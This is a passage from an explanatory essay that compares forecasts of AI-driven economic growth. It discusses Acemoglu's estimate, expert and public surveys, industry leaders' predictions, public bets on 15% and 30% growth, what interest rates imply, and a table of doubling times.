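The formula can't produce explosive growth for long, whatever the inputs, because it measures a one-time saving on a fixed list of tasks, and no saving can exceed 100%. That makes it reasonable for estimating what AI as a tool might add in a decade, but it leaves out the loop in which AI workers produce more AI workers. Acemoglu's inputs also look low after two more years of progress. By the Anthropic Institute's measure, AI is already involved in 1.4% of tasks, compared with the 4.6% that Acemoglu's first two inputs imply for the whole decade, though the definitions differ somewhat.

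The White House argues that the boost to GDP from AI investment already seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But Acemoglu's forecast, one of the lowest, was about AI's effect on productivity, which spending on data centres doesn't measure.

### What experts and company leaders expect

About 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The institute has also asked academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to predict economic growth. The median in every group was 2.5% a year, although they expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The typical AI company employee in the survey therefore disagreed with the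 industry's best-known predictions.

Korinek and his coauthors surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI rather than growth. Putting their answers into the model gave median growth of 5.3% in 2030, with the middle half of respondents between 3% and 10%. The public's median in the other survey was 2.5%. Apparently, people who expect a lot from AI either don't work out what that would mean for output or doubt that the gains would add up as they do in the model.

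Company leaders expect much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite growth forecasts for 2025–2035, compiled by the economist Tom Cunningham, as evidence that AI insiders commonly predict double-digit growth. They mention Amodei's figure of 10–15% and report that Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post about economic doublings. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish. He was probably describing the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, in which output in 2030 is 49% above its 2024 level. GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024, so that increase would bring it close to $44 trillion.

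These people run or work for companies that need investors to believe AI will be worth a great deal, and Moll and Imas list motivated reasoning among the possible explanations for their high forecasts. They also see unreleased models and internal data that economists don't, so their predictions deserve some weight. It is hard to know how much, because the need for investment and the inside information would both raise their forecasts.

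### A bet on 15%

Moll proposed a bet on the question in August 2026. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. Measuring from the peak excludes rebounds from recessions. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

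The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At these four-to-one odds, a bet on 15% growth breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. In a November account that EconoTimes summarizes, the economist Arnold Kling gives Moll's stake as $80,000 and lists Robin Hanson among those betting against 15% growth, so others may have joined since August. Hanson's position is consistent with his model, in which the possible dates for the next growth mode span more than a century.

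The 20% isn't necessarily anyone's actual estimate, because each side only has to think that the odds favour it. Money is also worth less to people who have become much richer, and the side betting on fast growth gets paid only if that has probably happened. MacAskill avoids part of this problem by giving any winnings to charity.

A single year of 15% growth would settle the bet, so it doesn't test for a new growth mode. Under the extreme scenario, the side betting on fast growth would win by the start of 2030. An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders is stricter: Barnett wins if world output rises 30% above its previous peak in one year before 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet* explains that a 30% rise in world energy use would also count, which protects Barnett if GDP doesn't reflect the change. The odds are again four to one. They agreed to pay in shares of a stock fund, whose value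 would probably rise in a boom.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets offer a way to check what investors expect. People who think they will be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so lenders have to offer them a higher return. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the standard equation for this,

r = ρ + θ · g,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is expected growth, ρ is people's impatience and θ is how quickly extra income loses its value to them. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% implies an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They add that fear of extinction should also raise rates, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come.

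No rich country today has real interest rates near 31%, or even near the 11–16% that would match Amodei's forecast. Investors as a group clearly don't think such growth is likely within the next ten years.

Investors could still think explosive growth is possible. Suppose they see a 20% chance that growth will average 15% over the next decade and an 80% chance that it will stay at 2%. The same theory then gives a ten-year rate of about 4.6%, only 1.6 points above the rate with no chance of a boom. If the boom filled only the second half of the decade, the rate would be 4%. The effect is small because people value savings most in the futures where they are poorest, which are the ones without a boom. Ordinary changes in inflation policy or government borrowing can move rates by as much. Interest rates are therefore good evidence against a consensus that explosive growth is coming, but weak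 evidence about odds like those in Moll's bet.

The extreme scenario is also inconsistent with the equation. Growth of 15.4% implies a return to capital of about 16%, but the return in the model is 8.3%. Korinek and his coauthors acknowledge that they left out this link and that including it could raise the return substantially. Capital would then be scarcer than they assume, and growth would probably be slower.

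### The forecasts as doubling times

Most of these forecasts are for the United States. A growth mode also has to last, so fast growth alone isn't enough for a "yes" in the last column.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time | A new mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 33 years | No |
| Anthropic Institute, modest | 2.4% | 29 years | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median | 2.5% | 28 years | No |
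| Aghion and Bunel | 3.1% | 23 years | No |
| Gad Levanon, to 2031, without a recession | 3–4% | 18–23 years | No |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% | 14–18 years | No |
| Anthropic Institute, substantial | 5.4% | 13 years | No |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years | Only if it lasted for decades |
| Threshold in Moll's bet | 15% | 5 years | One year would not be enough |
| Anthropic Institute, extreme | 15.4% | 4.5 years | Only if AI went beyond cognitive work |
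| Aschenbrenner; threshold in Barnett's bet | 30% | 2.6 years | Yes, if it lasted |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 100% | 1 year | Yes, if it lasted |

In the forecasts with doubling times of 13 years or longer, growth would be remarkable for a rich country, but the world economy doubled in 15 years in the period up to 1975 without leaving the industrial mode. A doubling time of about five years would be about four times as fast as recent world growth. This jump would be smaller than either of the two transitions in Hanson's blended fit, but about as large as the step to industry from his unexplained growth term with a 58-year doubling time. A jump as large as the one from farming to industry would cut the doubling time to a few months, faster than any forecast in the table.
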